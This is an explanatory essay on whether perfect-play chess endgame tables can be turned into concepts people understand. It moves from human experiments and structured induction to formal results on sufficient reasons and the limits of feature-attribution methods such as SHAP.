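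Queen against rook is less orderly. Jansen took one position, moved the queen to each square in turn, and recorded how far White was from winning. The distances were generally shorter when the queen gave check, and he could explain a few others, such as why White has trouble avoiding the rook's checks when the queen is on g7. But most of the numbers looked fairly random, and for many of them he saw no explanation other than showing "a large portion of the search tree". This is close to a direct observation of answers that people can't explain. Yet Roycroft had mastered rook against knight, where Jansen found the patterns even less regular. A player only needs to know how to find a move that keeps the win and brings it closer, not the exact distance for every square.

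Jansen's results also show where players stop being able to do that. In the master games, errors were rare within about seven moves of the win, where players could calculate to the end. They were also less common far from the win, where there are more good moves and general advice such as keeping White's king away from the edge works. Between about seven and 15 moves from the win, the masters' errors were large enough to cancel their progress. The win was too far away to calculate, and the usual advice failed. For example, giving check improves the chance of picking the best move in most positions fewer than ten or more than 28 moves from the win, but lowers it in most positions in between.

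Jansen used findings like these to build a rook-playing program that steered towards positions where people tend to make mistakes. His human subjects made larger errors on average against it than against a program that simply followed the table. So a position's difficulty for people depends on more than its distance from the win, and it is predictable enough for a program to exploit.

One possible explanation is that people can master an ending if it has a series of recognisable positions, each close enough to the last that they can reach it by calculation or a reliable rule. The four positions in Roycroft's third phase work like this. His fourth phase has no such positions for over 20 moves, which is longer than the stretch the masters failed to get through in queen against rook. But this inference is based on very few people, and Roycroft had spent months on the bishops, while the masters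 in Jansen's sample were playing ordinary games. These experiments also don't show whether another specialist, or Roycroft with ten more years, would have found such positions in the fourth phase.

### Three explanations of one win

If a long win has natural phases, several experts who study it should find roughly the same ones. Michie and Hayes-Michie ran a small trial of this with a 71-move win, the longest possible in queen against two bishops. Roycroft sent the moves to 13 chess masters, four of them grandmasters, and asked them to describe the main features of the play. He enclosed his five phases of the other ending as a model. Only three replied, and they asked to remain anonymous.

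One of the three experts found no stages in the win. A second divided it into four stages, the first three ending at moves 5, 24 and 60. The third divided it into three stages, ending at moves 10, 43 and 71, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The first and third experts thought the queen won mostly without the king's help, but the second thought White had to bring the king to the centre and that a whole stage of the win served this purpose.

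The second master wrote much more than the others and had extra information from the computer. He or she could name a purpose for many short manoeuvres and thought all of them were already known. But the master had no explanation for how a player could find them in the right order, and suspected that no organised pattern for this existed. People invent phases to translate the computer's play, the master wrote, "but are they really there?" For teaching, the master was willing to use patterns whether they were "real or imaginary".

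Three replies are too few to settle whether the phases are real. The disagreement shows that someone can give a sensible account of a long win without identifying anything another expert would recognise. Roycroft's five phases rest on one person's reading and could have the same weakness. A fairer test would be to teach each account to a different group of players and see which group won more often against the table. The same reply mentioned a simpler lesson from the table, that the queen wins except against one defensive formation known since the 1760s. A player who knows this will try to win a position they might otherwise have given up as a draw, even without understanding the 71 moves.

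### Wins hundreds of moves long

The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé has collected the longest wins that computers have found, including one with rook and knight against two knights. In 1991, Lewis Stiller discovered that this win could take 243 moves to reach a decisive capture, with mate three moves later. In 2000, Thompson and Peter Karrer computed the distance to mate directly and found that the defender could hold out for 262 moves by allowing an earlier capture that led to a slower mate. The two lines are the same up to White's 205th move. Both are perfect play, the first measured by moves to a capture and the second by moves to mate.

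Krabbé wrote that a grandmaster would understand the 262 moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. He was just as baffled by a win of 549 moves, which a team at Moscow State University found in the ending of queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight. He thought at least 1,000 of the 1,097 moves the two sides make were ones he could never understand. White's king visits all but 12 squares of the board, and White doesn't drive Black's king to the edge, as it would in a normal win. The decisive position appears suddenly, with Black's king near the middle.

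Krabbé took the positions after Black's 100th, 200th, 300th, 400th and 500th moves and asked whether anyone could put them in order. To him, all five looked equally far from a win, and Black seemed to have more freedom after 400 moves than after 200. Silver had a similar reaction to an eight-piece ending in which White needs 273 moves to reach a clearly winning position. White's king travels around the pawns and down to the other end of the board, and after 129 moves it goes back the way it came.

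Friedel tried a smaller version of this test on Kasparov and four leading analysts who were helping him prepare for a world championship match. In his ChessBase account, Friedel showed them two positions from a win of about 200 moves. White needed eight accurate moves to get from one to the other, and any other move would have allowed a draw. He asked which position came first. After a few minutes they laughed and said it was impossible to tell.

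Krabbé and Friedel report what strong or experienced players could not see, but neither measured it. Friedel gave his subjects a few minutes with one pair of positions, and they gave no answer that he could mark right or wrong. A guess would have had an even chance of being correct. Krabbé's five positions would be a harder test, since only one of their 120 possible orders is correct, but he reports only his own impression. Showing many pairs like Friedel's to many players and counting the correct answers would measure how well players can judge them. The test would also be worth repeating after the players had studied the ending, because Browne and Leko both did better on their second attempt.

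Haworth, who catalogues record-length wins, has suggested that chess principles might one day explain them, but Krabbé thinks this is very unlikely. In their 1998 paper, Haworth and Velliste hope for "simple and usable endgame theories", although they aren't sure such theories exist. They put most of their trust in people and computers working together. Their best example is a trilogy by the English grandmaster John Nunn, who used Thompson's tables to analyse more than 20 endings. In the last volume, in 1995, Nunn wrote that he was confident endings would continue to be explained "in more human friendly terms". His books show that an expert with a table can correct old verdicts and find new ideas in endings of up to five pieces. They are weaker evidence about wins of several hundred moves with six or seven pieces, and Haworth and Velliste don't report whether the books' readers played the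 endings better.

Krabbé's examples count less against Nunn's hope than they seem to, because the tables give the fastest win and a person only needs some way to win. One of the three masters said of queen against two bishops that a player needs an organised procedure but needn't find the shortest solution. In queen against rook, White usually has only one fastest move but between 15 and 25 moves that keep the win, which leaves room for a slower, tidier plan. André Chéron's handbook on endings describes one in seven pages. But each of the eight moves that Friedel showed to Kasparov's team was the only winning move, so any plan would have to produce exactly the moves in the table.

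## Can a table of answers be turned into concepts people can use?

A player with a plan for winning an endgame remembers a few goals and calculates only far enough to reach the next one. This takes less memory than a table of answers and less calculation than a search. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) wanted learning programs to produce knowledge like this that users can understand, as well as knowledge that is more accurate or cheaper to deliver. His "human window" is the range of programs that use little enough memory and calculation for a person to follow.

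Michie worried about the practical effects of programs that their operators can't understand. In the 1970s the steel company Hoogovens automated a rolling mill and kept its operators on to supervise. According to Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, the operators didn't fully understand the control program, so they stood well back and intervened too late, and productivity fell below that of mills with traditional controls.

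### Four programs for queen against rook

*From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, compares four ways to program the ending of queen against rook. This comparison is the clearest example of the two ends of the range and the window between them.

One program, Thompson's table, needs a great deal of memory and almost no calculation. A person could also print it like a telephone directory and look up each position. At the Toronto conference, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, repeatedly failed to win against the table's defence. They wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but nobody could tell them because the table contained only moves.

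A program that stores only the rules of chess and searches the whole game tree is at the other extreme. As with backward induction, a person can understand the method but can't carry it out, because short-term memory holds only a few layers of moves and replies. So a player learns nothing about the ending from either extreme.

Each of the other two programs starts from one of these extremes and moves toward the middle. One shrinks the table by collecting all the positions for which the table gives the same move and looking for features that distinguish them from other positions. It can then replace their separate entries with a rule to play that move whenever a position has those features. The rules take up much less memory than the table, but the program has to test each position's features.

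A chess expert shortens the search by dividing the ending into subgames. Each has a goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge, that makes the rest of the win easier. A few simple features determine which subgame to play, and the program searches only as far as that subgame's goal. This greatly reduces the search because a game tree grows exponentially with depth. For the simpler ending of king and pawn against king, Shapiro estimates that a full search would run to 38 half-moves with about seven moves per position, giving 7³⁸, or about 10³², positions. Four searches of ten half-moves each would visit about a billion.

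| Program | Memory | Calculation | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of moves | Very large | One lookup | No | Yes |
| Rules that give a move | Moderate | Testing features | If the features are meaningful | Yes |
| Rules that give a subgame | Small | Testing features and short searches | Yes | Yes |
| Full search | Very small | Very large | Yes | No |

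Van Emden and Vellino place both kinds of rules in the human window. They also argue that if an idealised market sold arbitrarily weak and cheap computers, the cheapest one able to play the ending would run one of these middle programs, so saving money would favour concepts. They have no measurements to support this, and they concede that any real computer can hold the table.

A program can also be small without being understandable. In 1977, D. Beal wrote 48 rules that separate wins from draws in king and pawn against king. The rules are correct, but Shapiro calls them "completely opaque to human inspection". In the same year, M. Bramer used his own knowledge of chess patterns to write roughly 20 rules for choosing White's moves in that ending. The two programs are similar in size, so how understandable they are depends on whether the features in their rules mean anything to a player.

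### Splitting a problem into named parts

Shapiro wanted rules that a person could understand and also check in their head against any position. He worked with ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan that learns a decision tree from examples, each consisting of a list of features and the right answer. ID3 builds a tree from a few examples, tests it on the others, adds some of those it got wrong and starts again, until no errors remain. The resulting trees were often correct and hard for people to follow. Shapiro and Tim Niblett's remedy, structured induction, works like this:

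1. An expert lists the features that matter most to the question, such as whether White wins.
2. A programmer writes code for the simple features. The expert treats every other feature as a subproblem and splits it in the same way, until only simple features remain.
3. Starting with the lowest subproblems, the expert supplies positions with their answers, and ID3 learns a small tree for each subproblem.
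4. The expert looks for positions that the tree gets wrong and adds them to the examples. If two examples have identical features but different answers, then either an answer is wrong or the features are inadequate.
5. The expert names the finished tree, which then counts as a single feature in the tree above it.

Nearly all the trees have a simple shape, in which each question either settles the answer or leads to the next question.

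Shapiro's first test was king and pawn against king with Black to move, which has 83,622 legal positions. Niblett chose the subproblems, and the answers came from an existing table. One subproblem was whether the pawn can reach the last row without its king moving. Another dealt with pawns on the edge of the board, where the usual principles fail. The top-level tree also needed an extra feature for positions where White has two plans and Black can stop either but not both. The six trees had 7 to 20 nodes each, counting both questions and answers, and together they classified every position correctly.

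Much of the six weeks' work went into rare exceptions. When Shapiro removed two features for special cases, the tree for the running pawn shrank from 17 nodes to 13 and was still right 99.998% of the time, with errors in about two positions. For harder problems, he suggested leaving out such exceptions so that the rule stays inside the human window, and having people deal with the remaining cases in some other way.

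### A pawn one step from promotion

In the second, much less familiar ending, White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, against Black's king and rook. There are 209,718 legal positions with White to move. Shapiro found nothing about it in the chess books he consulted, and the masters he asked thought nobody could write down a complete set of rules for it. At first there was no table of answers either, so all the examples came from people.

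White normally wins by promoting the pawn, so the experts organised the problem around how Black can prevent or delay promotion. One way is a skewer, an attack along a line on two pieces in which the front piece must move and expose the one behind it. The top-level tree has up to five questions to answer for each position, stopping at the first "yes".

| Question | Answer if yes | Positions settled |
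|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | Won | 21,391 |
| Does Black have a good way to delay promotion? | Not won | 43,663 |
| Does Black control the promotion square? | Not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | Not won | 48 |
| Can Black prepare a skewer by giving check first? | Not won | 101 |
| None of these | Won | 108,434 |

Answering the question about delaying promotion requires another tree, which in turn uses others. The full solution has nine trees on four levels, with 108 nodes in all, and no tree uses more than seven features.

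The program can print the questions it answered to reach a verdict, and Shapiro shows how to condense this record into a reason. Suppose White's king is on g8 and the pawn on a7, while Black's king is on c7 and the rook on d4. The condensed reason is that Black's king controls the square from which the rook will attack two pieces at once, so Black gains enough time to stop White from winning. If the pawn becomes a queen on a8, the rook goes to d8 and attacks both White's king and the new queen. If White's king moves away, the rook takes the queen. If the queen takes the rook, Black's king takes the queen.

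This is a full explanation because a player can apply it to other positions. For example, if Black's king were too far away to protect d8, the queen could take the rook without being recaptured.

Shapiro saved the rules at four stages and later compared them with a table:

| Stage | Examples supplied so far | Positions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1,918 |
| 2 | 181 | 227 |
| 3 | 261 | 69 |
| 4 | 364 | 15 |

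Shapiro and two graduate students, none of them strong players, completed the first stage in four weeks, and their rules were right in 99.1% of positions. Removing nearly all the other errors took another six weeks, with the chess master Danny Kopec supplying examples meant to make the rules fail. Comparing the rules with the table then revealed the last 15 errors, and the printed reasons helped Shapiro correct them in under two hours. The comparison also revealed a mistake in the table, which counted a stalemate as a win for White.

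These rules replace only part of what a table can hold, because they separate wins for White from everything else but don't give the winning move or the distance to the win. They are also harder to apply than the number of nodes suggests. For example, a single feature in the tree tests whether White's king can control the square the rook needs, but the code for it has 33 statements. A player has to make the same judgement by looking at the board.

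### The same features without the names

To see what the expert's structure contributed, Shapiro gave ID3 all 36 basic features of the second ending at once. He generated 50 trees this way, all completely correct. These unstructured trees had about 96 nodes on average, slightly fewer than the structured solution, and took about 15% less computing to run.

Shapiro judged the unstructured trees to be much worse for a reader. Each was one large tree with no named parts, and an expert would often find the examples behind it meaningless. A correct unstructured tree required 175 examples, compared with 61 for the structured solution. When Shapiro trained unstructured trees on those 61 examples alone, they classified 72% of positions correctly on average, while answering "won" every time would have been right in 62%. He estimates that the expert's division of the problem supplied 84% of the solution's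 power to classify positions, but notes that this figure depends partly on how ID3 works.

The useful concepts came mostly from the experts, and the table served to check them. Shapiro thought the result was less understandable for king and pawn against king, where the table had supplied the answers. The programmers had often adjusted a feature to fix a single error, which left it "cumbersome and internally opaque". In the rook ending, each feature had to stay close to the expert's idea because the expert would later have to find its faults.

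### Can a program find the concepts itself?

If experts have no concepts for an ending, they can't divide it into meaningful parts. Michie and Hayes-Michie therefore wanted to extract concepts directly from tables, including the one for queen against two bishops, the ending on which their three chess masters had disagreed. They began with the far easier problem of deciding whether an arrangement of two kings and a rook is a legal position with White to move. About a third of the 262,144 arrangements are illegal, for example because the kings stand next to each other.

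Cigol, a program by Stephen Muggleton, invents new relations when these make its rules more compact. In one session, a user entered two illegal positions, both with the rook on h1. White's king was on c4 and Black's on d5 in the first, and they were on c5 and d6 in the second. Cigol first proposed that every position with the rook on h1, White's king on column c and Black's king on column d is illegal, which the user rejected. It then proposed that such a position is illegal if the rows of the two kings satisfy a new relation, which it labelled "p39". At that point the relation contained only two pairs, 4 with 5 and 5 with 6. The user recognised the idea and named it "adjacent".

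The program had found a useful grouping without an expert defining it beforehand, but the user already knew the concept. Someone studying a 71-move win may have no word for a new grouping, and no way to tell whether a proposed rule is true except by checking it against the table. Michie and Hayes-Michie also tried versions that accepted every proposal automatically, whose rules usually included false generalisations. They planned to test whether teenagers who didn't know chess could learn legality from examples, but their report gives no results. It also contains no concepts extracted by a program for queen against two bishops.

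### Does the person improve?

A rule that looks understandable may still not help anyone. In 1988, Michie distinguished three standards for machine learning. A program meets the weak standard if its performance improves with data, and the strong standard if it can also express what it has learned in explicit symbols. It meets the ultra-strong standard if people can also use these symbols to improve their own performance.

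Shapiro's thesis does not establish whether his rules meet the ultra-strong standard. He thought the printed version could work as a teaching manual, but he reports no trial with learners. Kopec compared three versions of the program's reasons and preferred the shortest, which is one expert's opinion of the wording. Shapiro writes that he knew nothing about the ending with the rook when he started and could later discuss it with Kopec as an equal. But he had spent weeks building and correcting the rules, practice that a reader of the manual would not have had.

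Thirty years after Michie set the standard, Muggleton and colleagues tested it on people in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. The participants couldn't work out a relation from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly after reading a definition learned by the program Metagol. A separate experiment showed that people's understanding of a program depends on its complexity and on whether its intermediate relations have meaningful names. A label like "p39" therefore makes a rule harder to understand, even when the rule is exact.

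Explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), by Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, people learned a simple two-player game with or without rules that a program had learned. The researchers set two limits, roughly on how complicated a rule is to take in and on how much work it takes to apply. Compared with people who learned without rules, those given rules within these limits played significantly better, and those given rules outside them played significantly worse. This strongly supports Michie's window, because it shows that an accurate explanation can be worse than none if it is too demanding. A later study by the same group, *Explanatory Machine Learning for Sequential Human Teaching*, found that people understood more when they learned simpler concepts before harder ones.

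These trials used small problems with rules that fit on a page. They show that a program can teach people something they would not have found themselves, but they do not show that this would work for an ending where experts have no concepts to start from.

### Concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint published in a journal in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach some of the world's best chess players something new. They drew on AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero has no table of perfect play, so its moves in complicated positions are very strong but may be wrong.

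For each position, AlphaZero's neural network computes a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for directions in this space of numbers that separate one kind of position from another, such as positions along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred from those along a line it rejected. Each direction was a candidate concept that had to pass two tests. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed it clearly, then checked whether that version chose the stronger one's moves more often in new positions. To test whether the concept was new to people, they checked whether it was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

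Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in a set of positions, studied similar positions along with AlphaZero's preferred play, and tried a new set. All four did better the second time. They received no definition in words, so they had to work out from the examples what the positions had in common.

With four players and no control group, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the concepts. Practice with the format, a general feel for AlphaZero's style or an easier final set could also have raised the scores. A better test would show a second group of grandmasters the same number of AlphaZero's moves, chosen without regard to any concept. The scores also measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than the quality of the moves. In an ending with a tablebase, the researchers could have checked whether the new moves were better.

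### How much of a table has reached people?

Whether this is possible depends on which part of the table one wants. Shapiro's rules correctly give the result of every position in two small chess endings, and removing the special cases from one of his decision trees would introduce about two errors. Others applied his method to a pawn on b7 instead of a7, again without using a table to build the rules, and the result was 94.8% correct. These figures are for a computer applying the rules, and nobody has measured how many positions a person would get right after learning them.

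When people choose moves, the loss is easier to see in how long they take to win than in wrong answers, as in the masters' games with queen against rook.

People have drawn far fewer usable concepts from the longest wins. Shapiro suspected that experts can put a smaller share of their skill into words as the problem gets more complex. Roycroft assured him that rook and pawn against rook, with only five pieces on the board, was already far beyond what the best players could judge or play reliably, let alone explain.

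## Is a single answer easier to explain than the whole function?

Even if nobody can explain a whole chess ending, a player may only want to know why one position is a win. This seems like a smaller task, because an explanation of one answer can ignore any part of the input that doesn't affect it. How much smaller depends on how much of the input can be ignored.

A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values fix the answer, whatever the other features are. The term comes from Darwiche and Hirth (2020), *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. When the majority function receives 110, the first two bits are a sufficient reason for the answer 1. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) calls a sufficient reason perhaps the simplest notion of an explanation, and notes that a smaller set of features covers more inputs and is therefore more general.

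### Three functions of 20 bits

The OR function on 20 bits has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs and returns 1 if at least one bit is 1. Any bit that is 1 is a sufficient reason for that answer, and each bit is 1 in half of all inputs. The function returns 0 for only one input, and to explain that answer a person has to cite all 20 zeros, since any bit they left out could have been a 1.

The parity function answers 1 if its input has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. That sentence describes the whole function, but the only sufficient reason for any single answer is the complete input, because flipping any bit changes the answer.

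For the third function, suppose someone fills in the table by tossing a coin for each entry, which almost certainly leaves it with no description much shorter than itself. Take one input and choose three bits to leave out. Those bits have eight combinations, one of which is the input itself, so the other seven entries must all match its answer. The chance of that is 1 in 2⁷, or 1 in 128. There are 1,140 ways to choose three bits from 20, so about 1,140 / 128 = 8.9 of them should work. The same calculation for other numbers of bits gives:

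| Bits left out | Ways to choose them | Other entries that must match | Expected number of ways that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 190 | 3 | 23.75 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 7 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 31 | 0.000007 |

An average of 0.15 means that at most about 15% of answers have a reason that leaves out four bits. Most have one that leaves out three, so a typical answer needs 17 of the 20 bits. A reason that uses 17 bits covers eight of more than a million inputs, which is hardly better than listing eight entries of the table.

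A formula in *On the Statistics of the Number of Fixed-Dimensional Subcubes* (Janson, Seidler and Zeilberger, 2023) confirms the figure of 8.9. It gives an average of 583,680 blocks of eight inputs that share the answer 1, and by symmetry there are as many for 0. Multiplying the total by eight and dividing by the number of inputs gives 8.9. Sufficient reasons also leave out few bits in larger random functions. *On the Complexity of Hazard-Free Formulas* (2024) shows that a sufficient reason for the answer 1 in a random function of n bits almost certainly leaves out no more than about log₂ n of them, which is about ten for a thousand bits.

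Parity is easy to describe as a whole but has the longest possible reason for every answer. Other functions are hard to describe as a whole but have a short reason for every answer. For example, a decision tree that asks 20 questions on the way to each answer, each about one of a thousand yes-or-no features, has over a million end points. If someone chose its questions and answers at random, it would have no short description. But every answer would still have a sufficient reason of at most 20 features, the ones on its path. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, suggest that this is perhaps the most fundamental reason why people find decision trees interpretable.

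An answer can be easy to explain even when its sufficient reason is long. "There are seven 1s, and seven is odd" is a good explanation of a parity answer. It works because it uses a new feature, the number of 1s, which reduces the reason to one item. Shapiro's chess experts shortened reasons in the same way, by supplying features such as whether White can safely capture the rook. The shortest possible reason therefore depends on the available features, and explaining a single answer may require the same concepts as explaining the whole function.

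### Reasons with a few exceptions

A reason can be much shorter if it only has to hold nearly always. Blanc and colleagues note that one feature may settle an answer with an error of 1% even when an exact reason would need every feature. For example, a function could return the first of 20 bits, but reverse it whenever exactly one of the other 19 is 0. If all 20 bits are 1, flipping any one of them changes the answer, so the exact reason contains all 20. But only 19 of the 524,288 inputs that start with a 1 are exceptions, so "the first bit is 1" gives the right answer for 99.996% of them.

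Allowing exceptions helps much less with the random table. If a reason has to be right for at least 90% of the inputs it covers, there are on average 2.4 ways to leave out four bits. There are only 0.04 ways to leave out five, so a person would still have to cite about 16 bits.

Blanc and colleagues also designed an efficient method for finding reasons of this kind that only queries the function. In effect, it follows one path through an approximating decision tree that may be too large to build. The method succeeds for most inputs but not all, and the length it guarantees for a reason depends on the average length of the exact reasons. For a random table, the exact reasons are nearly as long as the input, so the guarantee is of little use.

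### How hard is it to find the smallest reason?

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees with two kinds of neural network, perceptrons and multilayer networks. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and answers 1 if the total reaches a threshold, while a multilayer network passes its inputs through several layers of such sums. In the table below, "fast" means the time needed grows at most as a power of the size of the input and model.

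| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features fix the answer? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Do some k features or fewer fix it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing k features or fewer change it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other features give the answer 1? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

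A problem is in NP if someone with the right hint can quickly confirm a "yes", and in coNP if they can quickly confirm a "no". For example, a single input that keeps the chosen features but gets a different answer confirms that those features aren't enough. A fast method for a complete problem would give fast methods for every other problem in its class. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ seem to be harder still. Even someone given the right features for a multilayer network must check that no values of the other features change the answer, which is itself a coNP-complete problem. The class #P consists of counting problems. Most computer scientists believe that these problems lack fast methods, but nobody has proved it for any of them.

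To find a smallest reason for a perceptron's answer, it is enough to rank the features by how strongly they push towards that answer, then take them in order until they guarantee it. Suppose four inputs are all 1, their weights are 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the threshold is 5. The two strongest features add up to 5 even if the other inputs become 0, and no single feature reaches 5, so the smallest reason has two features.

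For a decision tree, the path to an answer is already a sufficient reason, and a computer can quickly drop features from it until no more can be dropped. But the result may be much larger than the smallest sufficient reason. Suppose a function of 20 bits answers 1 if the first bit is 1 or if all the other 19 are, and the input is all 1s. The first bit alone is enough. Someone who starts with all 20 bits and drops the first one is left with the other 19, and can't drop any of those. Finding the smallest reason means comparing many combinations of features.

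*Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022) notes that if P is not equal to NP, no efficient method can take the short description of an arbitrary function and always find even a roughly small reason. The search is easier with a full table. According to *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), a computer can find reasons in a time that grows as a power of the table's size, though the table doubles in size with every added bit. So in the random table of 20 bits, a computer can easily find the smallest reason, but that reason is long, at 17 bits. In a large network, a short reason may exist that no one can find.

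*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that when exceptions are allowed, it becomes difficult even to find a reason that contains no smaller one. This is because fixing more of the input can make the answer less likely. Under the majority function, for example, a random input gets the same answer as 110 half the time. Fixing the third bit at 0 lowers this to a quarter, because both of the other bits then have to be 1. A computer therefore can't stop when dropping any single feature fails, because dropping two together might work.

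Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) found in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that this problem disappears when one averages over all inputs, because fixing another feature never lowers the average. In the majority function, for example, fixing the third bit at whatever value it has raises the average agreement from 50% to 62.5%. One can therefore start with all the features and drop them one at a time until no more can be dropped. This is fast for decision trees with independent features. It is also fast for any model that runs quickly, if the average is over a fixed set of data. For a single answer from a neural network, the same task is NP-hard, and no fast method can get within any fixed factor of the smallest reason unless P equals NP.

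This is weaker evidence than it looks that whole functions are easier to explain than single answers, because Bassan and colleagues' global reasons only list the features that matter on average. For parity, the list contains all 20 bits but omits the rule that explains the function, which is that the output depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

Barceló and colleagues warn that their results concern the worst case, and they don't claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of interpretability. Computational difficulty differs from difficulty for people, so a computer may instantly find the smallest reason for a perceptron's answer, but a person may still struggle to understand that reason if it has 400 features.

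### Explaining one winning move

A person explaining why a move wins a game has to consider every reply the opponent could make. They need to give only one good move after each reply, but must then consider every reply to that move, and so on until the win. These moves and replies form a proof tree.

Suppose the defender always has ten legal moves and mate comes on the winner's nth move. The proof tree then has 10ⁿ⁻¹ lines of play, which is ten for a mate in two, 10,000 for a mate in five and a billion for a mate in ten. A full search in which both sides have ten moves would have 10²ⁿ⁻¹ lines, or a billion for the mate in five. The proof tree is much smaller because it needs only one move for the winner in each position, but it still grows exponentially with n.

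Different lines often reach the same position, so one can merge them. A merged proof never needs more positions than the table contains. For the longest win in queen against rook, assuming ten replies a turn, merging reduces about 10³⁰ lines to fewer than two million positions. That is still far too many for a person to follow, and in the worst case the proof of one answer is a large part of the table.

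How easy a win is to explain depends less on its length than on how many replies need different treatment. In the king-and-rook position three half-moves from mate, Black has only one legal reply, so the whole proof is one line. When a pawn can advance to promotion without being stopped, the win may take longer, but the same plan answers nearly every reply, so the proof is still short enough to follow.

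Explaining why another move doesn't win requires a separate tree, in which the two sides swap roles. The explainer now chooses one defence for Black and must answer everything White might try. If the other move only draws, the tree can't end in checkmate, so the explanation must identify a set of drawn positions in which Black can always answer White's move by staying in the set. If White has 20 legal moves and only one wins, a full comparison requires 19 of these refutations. For a run of moves like the one Friedel showed to Kasparov's team, a complete account would include a refutation of every alternative at every turn. In Nim, the binary sum makes such comparisons easy.

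### What would have changed the answer?

People often ask why they got one answer and not another. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values can be changed to give a different answer while all other features stay the same. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a function of three bits that answers 1 if the third bit is 1 or if the first two are both 1. For the input 100 the answer is 0, and the only sufficient reason with no unnecessary parts is that the second and third bits are both 0. Each of those two bits is a contrastive reason on its own.

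Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, one could change the answer by altering the contrastive features while keeping the sufficient ones fixed, so those fixed features wouldn't be sufficient. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) uses a stronger form of this relationship. If reasons with unnecessary features are left out, the complete list of one kind of reason determines the complete list of the other.

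An answer can have short contrastive reasons but only long sufficient ones, or the reverse. For the parity of 20 bits, changing any one bit reverses the answer, so each bit is a contrastive reason and a sufficient reason has to contain all 20. If three bits of an OR input are 1, any one of them is a sufficient reason, but all three have to change to reverse the answer.

A contrastive reason names the features to change but not their new values. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore define a counterfactual explanation that gives the new values and lists any other features that must stay the same to guarantee that the answer changes. In their three-bit example, setting the third bit to 1 guarantees the answer 1 whatever the values of the other bits. Setting the second bit to 1 guarantees this answer only if the first bit stays at 1. In tests on neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, these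 explanations generally required no more changes than those from popular methods that offer a single altered input, and they also guaranteed the result for a whole region of inputs.

### What attribution scores leave open

Many tools for explaining learned systems give each feature a score. Two of the most common, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, take the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data, and divide it among the features. Each score is the share of the difference credited to that feature, and the scores add up to the whole difference, a property called completeness.

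People often read more into SHAP scores than they measure. For the parity of 20 bits, with all inputs equally likely, the average output is 0.5. If the answer is 1, SHAP divides the 0.5 difference equally among the bits, so each gets 0.025. These scores look negligible, but flipping any one bit reverses the answer.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what feature scores can show about models with continuous inputs. The result covers scoring methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would have by itself. It concerns using a feature's score alone to decide between two ways the output might respond to small changes in that feature. If the model could be any of a moderately rich class, such as reasonably complex neural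 networks, no rule for deciding is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

A model with one feature shows how the proof works. Completeness forces the score to equal the output at the given input minus the average output. Raising or lowering the function far from that input changes the average, so the score can take any value while the function stays the same nearby. When the score is zero, the output near the input could therefore rise steeply, fall steeply or stay flat. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works for models with many features.

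The theorem concerns the worst case. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most of these methods give the right answer, and it doesn't directly cover features that are only 0 or 1. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on neural networks trained on real data, using them to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did better on tables of data, but not on images.

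Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know, then run the model repeatedly to find out. For a function of 20 bits, 20 runs show which bits change the answer when flipped alone, and another 190 test every pair of flips.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a problem that arises when two features carry much the same information. One well-trained model may rely mainly on the first and an equally good one on the second. Accurate rankings of the two features would then differ between the models, so any ranking used for both would be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid both the inconsistency and the error is to leave the two features unranked.

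### When is a partial answer enough?

*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a program that rejects a college applicant. The applicant has an SAT score below 1450 and a medium grade average, and failed the essay and the interview. The decision has two sufficient reasons. One is the failed essay and interview, and the other is the failed interview together with the SAT score and the grades.

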